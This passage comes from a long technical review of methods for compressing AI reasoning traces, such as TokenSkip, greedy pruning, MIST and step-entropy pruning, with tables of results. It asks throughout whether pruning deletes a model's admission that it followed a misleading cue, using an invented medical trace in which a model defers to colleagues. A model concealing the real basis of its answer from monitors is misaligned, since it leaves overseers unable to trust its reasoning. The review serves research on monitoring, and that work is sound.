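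Pan and colleagues also tested the classifier on text other than council meetings. In one test, it compressed the worked examples in a GSM8K prompt to about a fifth of their length, and GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 79%. This is good evidence that the classifier keeps what a model needs from an example. But the test compressed only the input, and the model could still write its own reasoning in full.

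### Results on maths problems

Xia and colleagues tested TokenSkip on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. They used ordinary chat models, whose traces are a few hundred tokens long.

| Model and test | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | Unshortened | 93.1% | 313 | 1.00 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.6 | 92.7% | 181 | 0.58 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.5 | 91.4% | 157 | 0.50 |
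| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Unshortened | 83.7% | 315 | 1.00 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.5 | 74.4% | 171 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Unshortened | 86.2% | 213 | 1.00 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.9 | 86.1% | 198 | 0.93 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.7 | 82.5% | 150 | 0.70 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.5 | 78.2% | 113 | 0.53 |
| | Prompt: cut 50% of words | 83.7% | 189 | 0.89 |
| | Hard cut-off, 0.5 | 7.0% | 104 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Unshortened | 48.6% | 503 | 1.00 |
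| | TokenSkip, 0.7 | 46.7% | 349 | 0.69 |
| | TokenSkip, 0.5 | 40.2% | 292 | 0.58 |

The second row is the result Xia and colleagues report in their abstract. Qwen2.5-14B used 42% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy, or about five more wrong answers on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Smaller models lost more accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 13.8% to 21.8%, though it answered 1.8 times as fast.

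Both baselines are easy to beat. The hard cut-off stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, presumably often before it has stated an answer, so its 7% accuracy is little evidence about which words matter. The prompt baseline asks the model to reduce its words by a given percentage, but the model mostly ignored this and wrote 6% more when asked for a 10% cut. Chain of Draft shortened traces far more on the same test, so this baseline understates what prompting can do. But short drafts worked badly on small models, so TokenSkip may well be the better method for a model the size of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

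A more informative comparison changes only the method of choosing which words to delete. Xia and colleagues found that the model did worse when they pruned its training traces by surprisal than when they used the LLMLingua-2 classifier, and that it did better than with the classifier when GPT-4o chose the words. So the choice of words matters, but the researchers didn't train a model on traces with randomly deleted words, which would have shown how much of the result depends on scoring the words at all.

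Part of the saving measured on MATH-500 comes from cutting traces off. Many of the shortened traces ran into the length limit, so Xia and colleagues lowered that limit in proportion to the ratio. With the original limit restored, the model at ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than the unshortened model. They also tried ratios of 0.3 and 0.4, but the model no longer kept to the requested length.

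### Marcus, Leo and Deanna

Xia and colleagues illustrate the pruning with a school math problem. The task is to find Leo's age, given that Marcus is half as old as Leo and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. The table shows each step of the trace beside the tokens the classifier kept.

| Full step | After pruning |
|---|---|
| Deanna is 26 years old. | Deanna 26 |
| Marcus is five years younger than Deanna, so Marcus is 26-5=21 years old. | Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21 |
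| Marcus is half of Leo's age, so Leo's age is twice Marcus's age. | Marcus half Leo's age twice Marcus |
| Since Marcus is 21, Leo's age is 2x21=42. | Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42 |

The pruned trace still contains all the numbers and names. The pruning removes verbs, units, one equals sign, the phrase "than Deanna", and the words "so" and "since", which Xia and colleagues single out as contributing little. A reader who has the question can still follow the calculation. Without the question, a reader can't tell from "Marcus five younger" who is older.

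On new problems, models trained this way also keep the same number of steps and drop words within each one. The dropped words are mainly connecting words, as in the short drafts, and aren't needed for arithmetic. This is better for a monitor than a prompt that lets a model skip steps entirely, because part of every step is still written down.

### Can a model restore the missing words?

Xia and colleagues recognise that the clipped style is harder to read, and suggest using a language model to restore the full text. They tried this on the pruned Marcus trace with LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, and both wrote a correct, readable solution. They write that this ability "ensures that the interpretability of compressed CoTs is maintained", and that users who want the complete reasoning can have it recovered on request.

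One age problem is weak evidence for that conclusion. The restorer was also given the question, so a model able to solve the problem could have written those steps without using the pruned trace. A control could give the restorer only the question and the answer, 42. If it produced much the same text, the successful restoration would be little evidence of what the pruned trace contained. The prompt in the paper's appendix also contains a slightly fuller version of the trace than the one to be restored, with "years" and a second "Leo" put back.

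LLaMA's restoration also introduces the letters M, D and L and writes equations such as M = D − 5, none of which were in the original trace. The mathematics is right, but the text is a new solution to the same problem, not a record of how the first model solved it.

Council meetings are a harder test, because nobody can work out what a speaker said from the agenda. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 rebuild transcripts that the classifier had cut to about half their length. Their examples suggest that the compression lost essential information, although they conclude that it didn't. In one, GPT-4 turned a stray "CNN" in the automatic transcript, probably a mishearing, into a CNN representative at the meeting. A speaker had said that his energy programme was in 28 counties and had completed over 29,000 projects, but GPT-4 wrote that 20 out of 28 counties had completed 29,000 projects. The speaker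 had also said that the programme had been in California for three and a half years, and GPT-4 applied that figure to him instead.

The rebuilt transcript is smoother than the original, and a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect these errors. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used surprisal to decide what to delete. Of the four tasks they tried on the compressed text, reconstruction deteriorated fastest as they deleted more, while summaries and answers to questions held up better.

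Models sometimes say that they don't know instead of inventing what is missing. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 200 questions about compressed documents, it never said it didn't know when 20% of the content was gone, but did so for 27 of the 200 when 80% was gone. A model can give that reply to a question, but an instruction to restore the full text encourages it to fill every gap. A monitor would probably do better to ask "Does this trace say why the model chose A?" than to ask for a reconstruction of the whole trace.

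### The knee trace, pruned and restored

What follows is an argument from the invented knee case, not an experiment. Nobody has run the classifier on that trace. Pruning it by hand to half its length, 36 of 72 words, and keeping mostly nouns, adjectives and numerals as GPT-4 tended to, might give:

1. patient 70 one hot swollen knee X-ray calcium deposits cartilage
2. Gout A pseudogout C sudden attacks single joint
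3. Calcium deposits cartilage point pseudogout C
4. colleagues favour A
5. Gout knee hot swollen overnight A fits
6. answer A

The disclosure depended on the verb "defer", which has gone. It would have been easy to keep. Leaving out "point" in step 3 and keeping "defer" in step 4 gives a trace of exactly the same length that still reveals what happened. Whether a monitor learns the truth therefore comes down to how a classifier trained on council meetings ranks two verbs. (Surprisal might do better here, since "defer" is an unexpected turn in a medical argument, but that too is a guess.)

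A restorer would receive these 36 words and the question, which mentions the colleagues. For step 4 it might write "Most of my colleagues also favour A". The next sentence, about how gout can make a knee swell overnight, would make this read like a medical judgement that happens to agree with the majority. Or the restorer might write that the model deferred to the colleagues, which would be a correct guess based on the argument turning from C to A just after they appear.

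Different full traces can shrink to the same short one. Suppose 100 traces for this question all end up as the 36 words above. In 30 of them the model had deferred to its colleagues, and in the other 70 it had noted their opinion, set it aside and chosen gout on medical grounds. The restorer gets the same input every time, so it can't tell which traces were among the 30. However often it writes a disclosure, a monitor reading its output can do no better than one that flags traces at random. A more capable restorer would write better prose but wouldn't raise the monitor's score.

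The missing words in an arithmetic trace can be restored because they follow from the problem. A disclosure can't be restored this way because it doesn't follow from the medical facts, so a monitor needs the trace to state it.

The restoration tests started with full traces that were then pruned, so the restored text could be compared with the original. A trained TokenSkip model never writes a full trace, so its restored reasoning can't be checked this way. If the model leaves out that it deferred, the "complete" reasoning a user gets on request is text that the restorer made up.

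Filtering by correct answers may add to the problem. If a developer applied TokenSkip to medical questions with misleading cues, step 2 would remove the knee trace because its answer is wrong. It would tend to remove other traces in which a model admits following bad advice for the same reason. The model would then learn to shorten sound arguments but see few examples of how to shorten an admission. The filter makes sense for accuracy, and this effect is a prediction that would need testing.

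### Longer traces that don't end

Xia and colleagues had no budget to test reasoning models with long traces. Yuan, Yu and colleagues ran a version of that test in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (May 2025). They took maths traces by DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time, pruned them with TokenSkip's method, and fine-tuned three chat models on the result. They did the same with their own method, conditional token selection. The ratios below apply to the training traces, and the token counts are for Qwen2.5-14B's output on MATH-500 after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on unpruned traces, the model scored 90.2% and used 5,012 tokens.

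| Ratio in training | Accuracy, TokenSkip | Tokens, TokenSkip | Accuracy, conditional selection | Tokens, conditional selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.6% | 4,941 | 91.6% | 4,703 |
| 0.8 | 83.4% | 5,549 | 90.8% | 4,922 |
| 0.7 | 78.2% | 6,566 | 86.4% | 3,310 |
| 0.6 | 62.8% | 8,595 | 81.0% | 3,787 |
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 9,824 | 75.6% | 2,036 |

When Yuan and colleagues used TokenSkip at ratios below 0.9, the model's output grew longer as they deleted more tokens from the training traces. At a ratio of 0.5, the model used almost twice as many tokens as before and got over half the problems wrong. On hard questions, it tended to repeat the same phrases until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

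Yuan and colleagues suspect that pruning removed the words a model uses to end its reasoning, because the classifier was trained on council meetings. They didn't isolate those words or put them back to see whether the loops stopped, so this remains a conjecture, though one of their comparisons supports it. Models trained on traces pruned by LLMLingua, an older surprisal-based method, also lost a lot of accuracy but wrote only about 2,000 tokens at a ratio of 0.5. Deleting half the tokens therefore doesn't cause loops by itself, and which half is deleted seems to matter.

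Their description of the loops is somewhat overstated. They write that most responses reach the maximum length, giving Qwen2.5-7B at a ratio of 0.9 as an example. But that model averaged 6,997 tokens on MATH-500, so at most about a fifth of its responses there could have reached the 32,768-token limit. Its responses were also slightly shorter on average than those of the same model trained on unpruned traces. The looping is clear at low ratios and on competition problems, but much less so under mild pruning.

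Several lines of the looping trace in the paper begin with a stray comma, apparently where the model would once have written an opening word such as "So" or "Wait". A classifier trained on meeting transcripts treats these words as filler, but in a long trace they often mark the point where a model gives up on one approach and tries another, which would be useful for a monitor to see.

Conditional token selection replaces the classifier with a score that takes the question and the answer into account. A language model, which Yuan and colleagues first trained on condensed maths reasoning, estimates how predictable each token is with and without that knowledge:

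score = 1 / P(token | earlier text) − 1 / P(token | question, answer, earlier text)

If knowing the question and answer raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, its score is 1/0.02 − 1/0.10 = 40. If the probability rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, the score is only about 1. Tokens that are surprising on their own but make sense given the answer score highest. Most of the improvement came from conditioning on the question and answer, and the specially trained model added less.

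In the knee trace, such a score could well favour the disclosure, because a model assigns "defer" a much higher probability when given both the colleagues' opinion and the answer A. But step 3 argues for pseudogout, which is less probable given answer A, so that step would score lower. The pruned trace might then keep the deference and lose the medical evidence against it. Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics, science questions and programming, so this example again goes beyond their data.

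### CtrlCoT and strong compression

In *CtrlCoT*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) make two criticisms of token pruning that are relevant to TokenSkip. The first, which they call "task-agnostic blindness", is that a general-purpose classifier will sometimes delete the numbers, operators and logical connectives on which a solution depends. The second is that pruned traces are fragmentary and unlike the fluent text a model normally writes, so they make poor training data. Fan, Cao and colleagues consider connectives indispensable, whereas Xia and colleagues regard them as redundant.

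Their own method first has a language model write each solution at four levels of detail. It then prunes the shortest version with an LLMLingua-2 classifier that they retrained on mathematics. A second model, trained on the pruned text, generates new short traces in more fluent prose. The final model learns from traces at all these lengths.

At the strongest compression setting on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.0% with 226 tokens using CtrlCoT, compared with 50.4% and 326 tokens using TokenSkip. The unshortened model scored 71.2% with 575 tokens, so even CtrlCoT lost 13 points. On GSM8K the two methods were closer, with CtrlCoT at 85.8% and 138 tokens and TokenSkip at 83.4% and 149. Removing the retrained classifier lowered CtrlCoT's MATH-500 score from 58.0% to 52.0%, which supports the complaint about blindness.

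In one of their examples, the task is to count the integers that satisfy |x − 2| ≤ 5.6. The TokenSkip model correctly lists the eleven integers from −3 to 7 but then answers 10. The unshortened model gets it right in 411 tokens and CtrlCoT in 131. A monitor could easily catch the TokenSkip model's mistake by counting the listed integers, so a shortened trace can still be good enough for checking arithmetic.

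CtrlCoT's fluent traces would be more pleasant to read and would probably score higher for legibility, but the way they are produced is less reassuring. When the language model writes its solutions at different levels of detail, Fan and colleagues give it the correct answer along with the problem and instruct it to write reasoning that justifies that answer. This does little harm in mathematics, because a valid derivation is a good justification even if the writer knew the result beforehand. But the same method would train a model, on a question like the knee case, to write a short, fluent medical argument for an answer that something else had already determined.

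## Greedy pruning: ranking tokens by their effect on the answer

TokenSkip's classifier doesn't run the reasoning model, so it can only estimate which words the answer depends on. A more direct method is to delete a word and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) do this one token at a time in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* and call the procedure greedy pruning.

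### The procedure

Greedy pruning starts from a finished trace and its answer. A language model, the pruner, computes how probable the answer would be without each token. The program deletes the token whose removal lowers that probability least, rescores the remaining tokens, and repeats this until the trace is short enough. The order of deletion ranks the tokens, with the most dispensable first.

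In the simpler version, harm means a fall in this objective:

log P(answer | question, kept tokens)

Suppose the whole trace for the question about Leo's age is "so Marcus is 21", and the probability of the answer, "42", is 0.90 when all four words are kept. The table gives invented probabilities of "42" after each possible deletion.

| Token deleted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
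| so | 0.90 | | |
| is | 0.89 | 0.88 | |
| Marcus | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The program deletes "so", then "is", then "Marcus", leaving "21". Deleting "Marcus" would have caused a 4-point drop in the first round but causes an 18-point drop in the third, when no other word is left to show what 21 refers to. Because a token's effect can change in this way, the program scores the tokens again after every deletion. On GSM8K, Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that a ranking computed once on the full trace predicted later deletions less well than one updated as the trace shrank.

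Their second objective also includes the probability of the trace itself:

log P(kept tokens, answer | question) = log P(kept tokens | question) + log P(answer | question, kept tokens)

The first objective preserves only the answer. The second, joint objective also preserves wording to which the pruner assigns high probability, so the result stays closer to what a model would write. Singh and Hakkani-Tür used the joint objective for their main experiments, and models trained on traces pruned with the answer-only objective were less accurate.

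As a side effect, the joint objective tends to favor deleting unexpected tokens. Each token adds the logarithm of its own probability to the total, so a token with a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only −0.01. Deleting an unexpected token therefore tends to raise the total, unless the words after it become harder to predict. Surprisal pruning keeps unexpected tokens instead.

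### Which tokens go first

To see what greedy pruning removes, Singh and Hakkani-Tür had a language model sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K traces into six categories. Under the joint objective, pruning kept numbers and mathematical symbols longest by a wide margin. The first tokens it removed were pronouns and other words that refer back to something. It also removed verbal descriptions of arithmetic, such as "twice" and "remaining", fairly early. It removed names, grammatical words and narration such as "first" and "so" at close to the average rate.

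The answer-only objective gave a similar order with much smaller differences, and symbols moved closer to the average. The preference for symbols may therefore come partly from the side effect just described, since the result of a calculation is easy to predict and keeping it carries little penalty. If so, the ranking in the main experiments reflects both a token's effect on the answer and its predictability. Singh and Hakkani-Tür write that the ranks are "not intended as faithful or causal explanations" of what the model computes.

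### Training on the pruned traces

Singh and Hakkani-Tür used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to generate and prune traces for GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro. They kept only the traces with correct answers and fine-tuned two weaker student models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on them. At equal lengths, greedy pruning produced more accurate students than pruning by TokenSkip's classifier, surprisal, an attention-based score or random deletion.

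Random deletion, a control that Xia and colleagues left out of their TokenSkip experiments, did much worse than greedy pruning on GSM8K when many tokens were removed, so the choice of tokens matters. But Llama 2 7B solved only 25% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, and even training on traces with randomly deleted tokens improved its accuracy. The students were learning to solve the problems as well as to be brief, so the result is weaker evidence about shortening the traces of a model that is already competent.

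On GSM8K, training a student model on traces with 30% of the tokens removed cut its average trace from 189 tokens to 134. A language model graded 1,000 of the pruned training traces and found the mathematical content intact in 94.5% of them and no gaps in the logic in 62%. Only 3.9% had no surface damage, though none were severely damaged. The grader was given the full trace alongside the pruned one, so it had the missing words, which a monitor wouldn't have.

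Greedy pruning requires a lot of computation. Removing 30% of a 250-token trace takes about 16,000 evaluations, and pruning 8,000 such traces took about 20 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. Removing the same proportion of a 5,000-token trace, which is not an unusual length for a reasoning model, would take about 6.4 million evaluations.

### Cheaper scores from inside the model

One possible shortcut uses attention, the weights a transformer gives earlier tokens as it processes later ones. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network on 200 GSM8K traces to take the attention a token received and predict the likelihood left after deleting that token. On 1,000 other traces, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values. A single ordinary run therefore contains much of the information that greedy pruning finds by trial and error, at least for Llama 3.1 8B on school maths.

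GoGI-Skip, which Zhuang (2025) proposed in *Adaptive GoGI-Skip*, uses gradients instead. If h is the model's internal state at a token in one chosen layer, the score is:

score = ‖∂L/∂h‖₁, where L = −log P(answer | trace)

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss L changes with each number in h, and a token's score is the sum of the absolute values of those rates. One backward pass through the model scores every token. A further rule then keeps more tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next, and another limits how many tokens in a row the program can delete.

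Trained on traces pruned this way, Gemma 3 4B used 113 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 258, and its accuracy went from 89.6% to 89.9%. TokenSkip at a ratio of 0.5 scored 84.3% with 133 tokens. Most of the advantage over TokenSkip seems to come from the two extra rules, since accuracy was still 89.1% when Zhuang kept the rules but replaced the gradient with TokenSkip's classifier.

On the maths training data, GoGI-Skip kept 93.1% of numerals but only 23.7% of general words. It can still damage arithmetic, and in one of Zhuang's examples it shortens "10 − 4 = 6" to "10 − 6". A disclosure consists almost entirely of general words. If "colleagues" and "defer" each survived independently at the rate for general words, both would survive only about 6% of the time. Rates for medical text could differ.

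MIST, from Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, combines two scores:

necessity = log P(answer | question, trace) − log P(answer | question, trace with the token's state set to zero)

sufficiency = log P(answer | question, the token's state alone) − log P(answer | question)

Necessity is the loss when the token's internal state is removed from the full trace. Sufficiency is the gain from copying that state into a run with no trace, which is called activation patching. Zhao and colleagues approximate both with gradients, using two backward passes per trace, and give necessity 60% of the weight. Scoring a training set took them at most one GPU-hour, compared with about 160 for greedy pruning.

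On 100 maths traces, the top 30% of tokens on one score overlapped with the top 30% on the other by 28%, about what chance would produce. A token's "effect on the answer" therefore depends on whether one removes it from a full trace or adds it to an empty one.

The next table compares MIST with TokenSkip, averaged over ratios from 0.5 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues describe the accuracy changes as relative in one place and as percentage points in another, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

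| Model and test | Accuracy change, MIST | Tokens saved, MIST | Accuracy change, TokenSkip | Tokens saved, TokenSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | −2.4% | 21.3% | −4.3% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −1.3% | 13.4% | −2.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | +5.3% | 9.3% | −4.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | +1.2% | 10.6% | −2.3% | 13.8% |

MIST was more accurate in every row, and Zhao and colleagues also found it ahead on two broader benchmarks. But the savings are modest, because the trained models shortened their output by less than the roughly 30% that ratios averaging 0.7 should have saved. GoGI's gradient score did badly in the same tests, with a drop of 11.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, but Zhao and colleagues used it without Zhuang's two extra rules.

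### Why a disclosure can rank as disposable

Greedy pruning and MIST both calculate the answer's probability with the question in context. In the knee case, the question still contains the colleagues' opinion after the disclosure is deleted, so the deletion may barely lower that probability. Even a score that measured the effect on the answer perfectly would rank such a disclosure among the first things to delete.

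Informative sentences can be redundant in this way. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested sentences that state a trace's conclusion, such as "therefore the answer is C". Removing them before giving the trace to a model made little or no difference to the model's accuracy. Words that tell a reader little can also affect a model's output. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting the word "and" changed a model's next-word prediction, although the same model, when asked, predicted no change. Pruning based on such effects could therefore keep an "and" but delete something more informative, such as an admission.

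The knee trace shows how this could happen under greedy pruning. To keep the example short, suppose the program deletes whole sentences, uses the answer-only objective and treats "The answer is A" as the answer. All the numbers are invented, and the probability of A starts at 0.93.

| Sentence deleted | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The findings | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2. Gout and pseudogout both cause sudden attacks | 0.91 | 0.94 |
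| 3. Calcium deposits point to pseudogout (C) | 0.97 | |
| 4. The model defers to its colleagues | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5. Gout also fits | 0.86 | 0.90 |

In the first round, the disclosure raises the probability of A more than any other sentence, because without it the trace gives evidence for C and then switches to A for no good reason. Sentence 3 makes A less likely, so the program deletes it first. Nothing in the trace then supports C, and the question still includes the colleagues' opinion, so removing the disclosure now lowers the probability of A the least. The program deletes it in the second round, which leaves only the case for gout.

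MIST and GoGI-Skip score the full trace only once, so with these numbers they would probably keep the disclosure. They might differ on sentence 3, because MIST's necessity score is negative for anything that makes the answer less likely, whereas GoGI's score ignores the direction of the effect, so GoGI-Skip could keep evidence against the answer. Both the disclosure and sentence 3 would be useful to a monitor. But if deleting the disclosure in the first round left A at 0.93 instead of 0.80, any score that measured this effect correctly would rank the disclosure as disposable from the start.

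### When the argument fails

How much the answer depends on the disclosure is partly a question of how strongly the cue acts without help from the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this on multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They compared two effects, each averaged over many questions:

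direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, trace written without hint) − P(hinted answer | question without hint, trace written without hint)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question without hint, trace written with hint) − P(hinted answer | question without hint, trace written without hint)

A large direct effect means the hint can change the answer even when the trace doesn't support it. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the hint appeared in metadata, and smaller when black squares marked the hinted option. For the professor's opinion, the hint closest to the knee case, which effect was larger varied with the model and the questions.

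The argument is therefore weakest when a cue works mainly through the trace. Even then, pruning by score might keep a sentence other than the admission. Zaman and Srivastava found that traces that didn't mention the hint still carried part of its effect, presumably by arguing for the hinted answer. That argument would score highly, like sentence 5 in the knee trace, but an admission beside it might not. In a manual check, their automated judge caught only 31% of the mentions, so some of these traces probably did mention the hint, which weakens this evidence.

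A developer could also change the objective and score tokens with the cue removed from the question:

log P(answer | question without the cue, kept tokens)

Only sentence 4 would then mention the colleagues' opinion, so removing it would probably affect the answer a lot. Leaving out only the cue requires knowing what it is, which is easy in an experiment but much harder in ordinary use. Leaving out the whole question avoids that problem, but facts that the trace merely copies from the question would then also score highly. Zhuang's published formula leaves the question out, so GoGI-Skip might keep disclosures better than MIST if the code follows the formula.

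With the joint objective, the result could go either way, because "defer" is itself unexpected but makes the switch to gout easier to predict.

Nobody seems to have measured how often pruning by any of these scores deletes a disclosure. Singh and Hakkani-Tür pruned only traces with correct answers, as did Zhao and colleagues, and Zhuang pruned the reference solutions supplied with the MATH dataset. None of them added cues or tested a monitor. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that researchers studying trace compression look almost exclusively at accuracy and token savings. They found that compression often reduced safety, resistance to hallucination and performance across languages, but they didn't test its effect on disclosures.

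The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could collect traces in which models admit to following a cue and traces in which they mention the cue but reject it, then prune both kinds to the same length, using each score and random deletion. Comparing a monitor's g-mean squared on the results would show whether answer-based scores are worse than random deletion at keeping the tokens the monitor needs. The researcher would have to keep traces with wrong answers in the sample, because misleading cues tend to produce them.

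## Step entropy: removing predictable steps, and the comparison with random deletion

Greedy pruning ranks tokens by how much the answer depends on them. Entropy-based pruning uses only the model's uncertainty as it wrote each part of the trace. The argument is that a step the model was almost certain to write adds little and can be cut. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to whole steps and reported that most of them could be removed. (Selective Context, the surprisal method, came from a different Li.) Its evidence included a comparison with random deletion, but a larger study repeated that comparison in July 2026 and found the opposite result.

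### Token entropy and step entropy

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy at that position is:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The sum runs over every token w that could come next. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If it gives one token 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might have written, while surprisal itself is calculated for the one it wrote.

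For a step of M tokens, Li and colleagues define two versions of step entropy:

total = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_M

mean = total / M

Suppose a 4-token step has token entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3, and a 20-token step has an entropy of 0.2 at every token. The short step has the lower total (2.0 against 4.0), but the long one has the lower mean (0.2 against 0.5), so the two versions would delete these steps in opposite order. Li and colleagues recommend the mean because totals favour keeping long steps. But their description of the pruning procedure refers to the formula for the total, so it isn't clear which version produced their results.

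They also offer a theoretical argument, based on this inequality:

information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps ≤ total entropy of the step

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that low-entropy steps are safe to delete, because "information" here means what a reader with unlimited computing power would learn. For example, a step that works through a long multiplication, with the model almost certain of each digit, has entropy close to zero because the earlier text already determines the result. Without that step, the model would have to do the whole multiplication at once, and might well fail.

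### The SKIP marker and the 50-problem test

Li and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open reasoning model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a full trace for a problem, and a program splits it into steps at the blank lines.
2. The program ranks the steps by entropy, taking no account of what each one does, such as checking earlier work.
3. It replaces a chosen share of the steps, starting with the lowest entropy, with a SKIP marker.
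4. The model receives the question and the shortened trace, and has to give its answer without reasoning further.

Removing steps this way doesn't reduce how much the model writes, because it has to produce the full trace first. The method is used to find which steps the answer doesn't need and to make training data. Anyone who uses it still has the full trace to show a monitor.

To decide how much to delete, Li and colleagues tried the procedure on 50 maths problems. With full traces, the model solved 37 (74%). It still solved 37 after they removed the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy, and 35 after they removed 90%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps instead, accuracy fell immediately, and once they had removed more than 40% of steps, the model did worse than with no trace. Random deletion gave results in between, with accuracy starting to fall when about 40% of steps were removed.

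These comparisons match the number of steps deleted, not the amount of text. Li and colleagues estimate that the 80% of steps they removed held only about 40% of the tokens, so the deleted steps were about half the average length and the surviving ones about three times the average. They report token savings of 16% to 45% over several benchmarks, so the 45% sometimes quoted for this result is the top of the range.

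Random deletion removes long and short steps alike, so deleting 40% of the steps removes about 40% of the tokens. Accuracy began to fall at that point, and low-entropy pruning reached its limit after deleting about the same amount of text. Removing the 20% of steps with the highest entropy would delete about 60% of the text. Low-entropy pruning may have done better simply because it deleted less.

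Li and colleagues then applied the 80% rule to other models and tests.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, pruned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GSM8K | 78.5% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH-500 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 56.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | AIME 2024 | 65.5% | 58.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 79.3% | 81.5% | 44.9% |
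| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 79.1% | 74.1% | 55.1% |

The GSM8K result is weak evidence about the effect of pruning, because pruning barely shortened the traces. On AIME 2024, three of the four models lost accuracy, but the exam has only 30 problems, so a drop of seven points is about two problems. Qwen3-8B's improvement is doubtful, because neither of its percentages is possible with 30 problems. They fit 23 correct out of 29 before pruning and 22 out of 27 after, which would mean the model got one fewer problem right.

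The best evidence comes from 130,000 training problems, on which pruning lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 62.2% in one collection and from 48.4% to 47.3% in the other. A loss this small on so many problems means that a lot of the text in the traces isn't needed to reach the answer. But Li and colleagues didn't try random deletion at that scale, so the result can't show that entropy is a good way to find the unneeded text.

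### Training a model to skip

Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-7B on about 70,000 of the shortened traces, leaving out the longest. The model then wrote 43% fewer tokens on GSM8K at the same accuracy. On AIME 2024 it wrote 42% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%.

A further round of reinforcement learning increased the saving on AIME 2024 to 57% at about the same accuracy. The reward favoured traces in which SKIP markers replaced at least 80% of the steps. When Li and colleagues left out the penalties for too many markers and for long responses, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51% and GSM8K traces nearly doubled in length. They attribute this to the model producing many useless markers.

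Unlike silent deletion, a marker at least shows the reader where a step is missing. If a program pruned the trace, someone can look up the text that the marker replaced. The trained model, like one trained with TokenSkip, produces no such text to look up.

### The re-test against random deletion

Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, made a fairer comparison by giving every deletion rule the same token budget. They tested six open reasoning models, two sizes each of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The questions came from MATH-500, three years of AIME, the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

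Each model wrote eight traces per question. A program then selected sentences until it had filled a budget of 1% to 90% of the original tokens, keeping them in their original order without markers. The model had to answer directly from these sentences. Candussio and colleagues discarded traces longer than 16,384 tokens, so the hardest problems are probably underrepresented.

The two papers name their rules in opposite ways. Li and colleagues call their method low-entropy pruning because it removes low-entropy steps. Candussio and colleagues name a rule after the steps it keeps, so their "high-entropy" selection matches Li and colleagues' method. Below, Li and colleagues' method is called "keep high" and its reverse "keep low".

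The measure is relative performance:

relative performance = accuracy with the shortened trace / accuracy with the full trace

With at least half of the trace removed, gpt-oss-20b retained 78% to 90% of its full performance on AIME 2025 under random deletion. It retained 60% to 89% when the high-entropy steps were kept, and 40% to 79% when the low-entropy steps were kept.

Candussio and colleagues compared the rules over all lengths by computing the area under the curve of relative performance against the share of tokens kept. This score is roughly the average relative performance, and a score of 1 means no loss at any length. The table gives the score for random deletion and the difference from it for the other two rules.

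| Model | AIME 2025, random | Keep high (Li) | Keep low | ZebraLogic, random | Keep high (Li) | Keep low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
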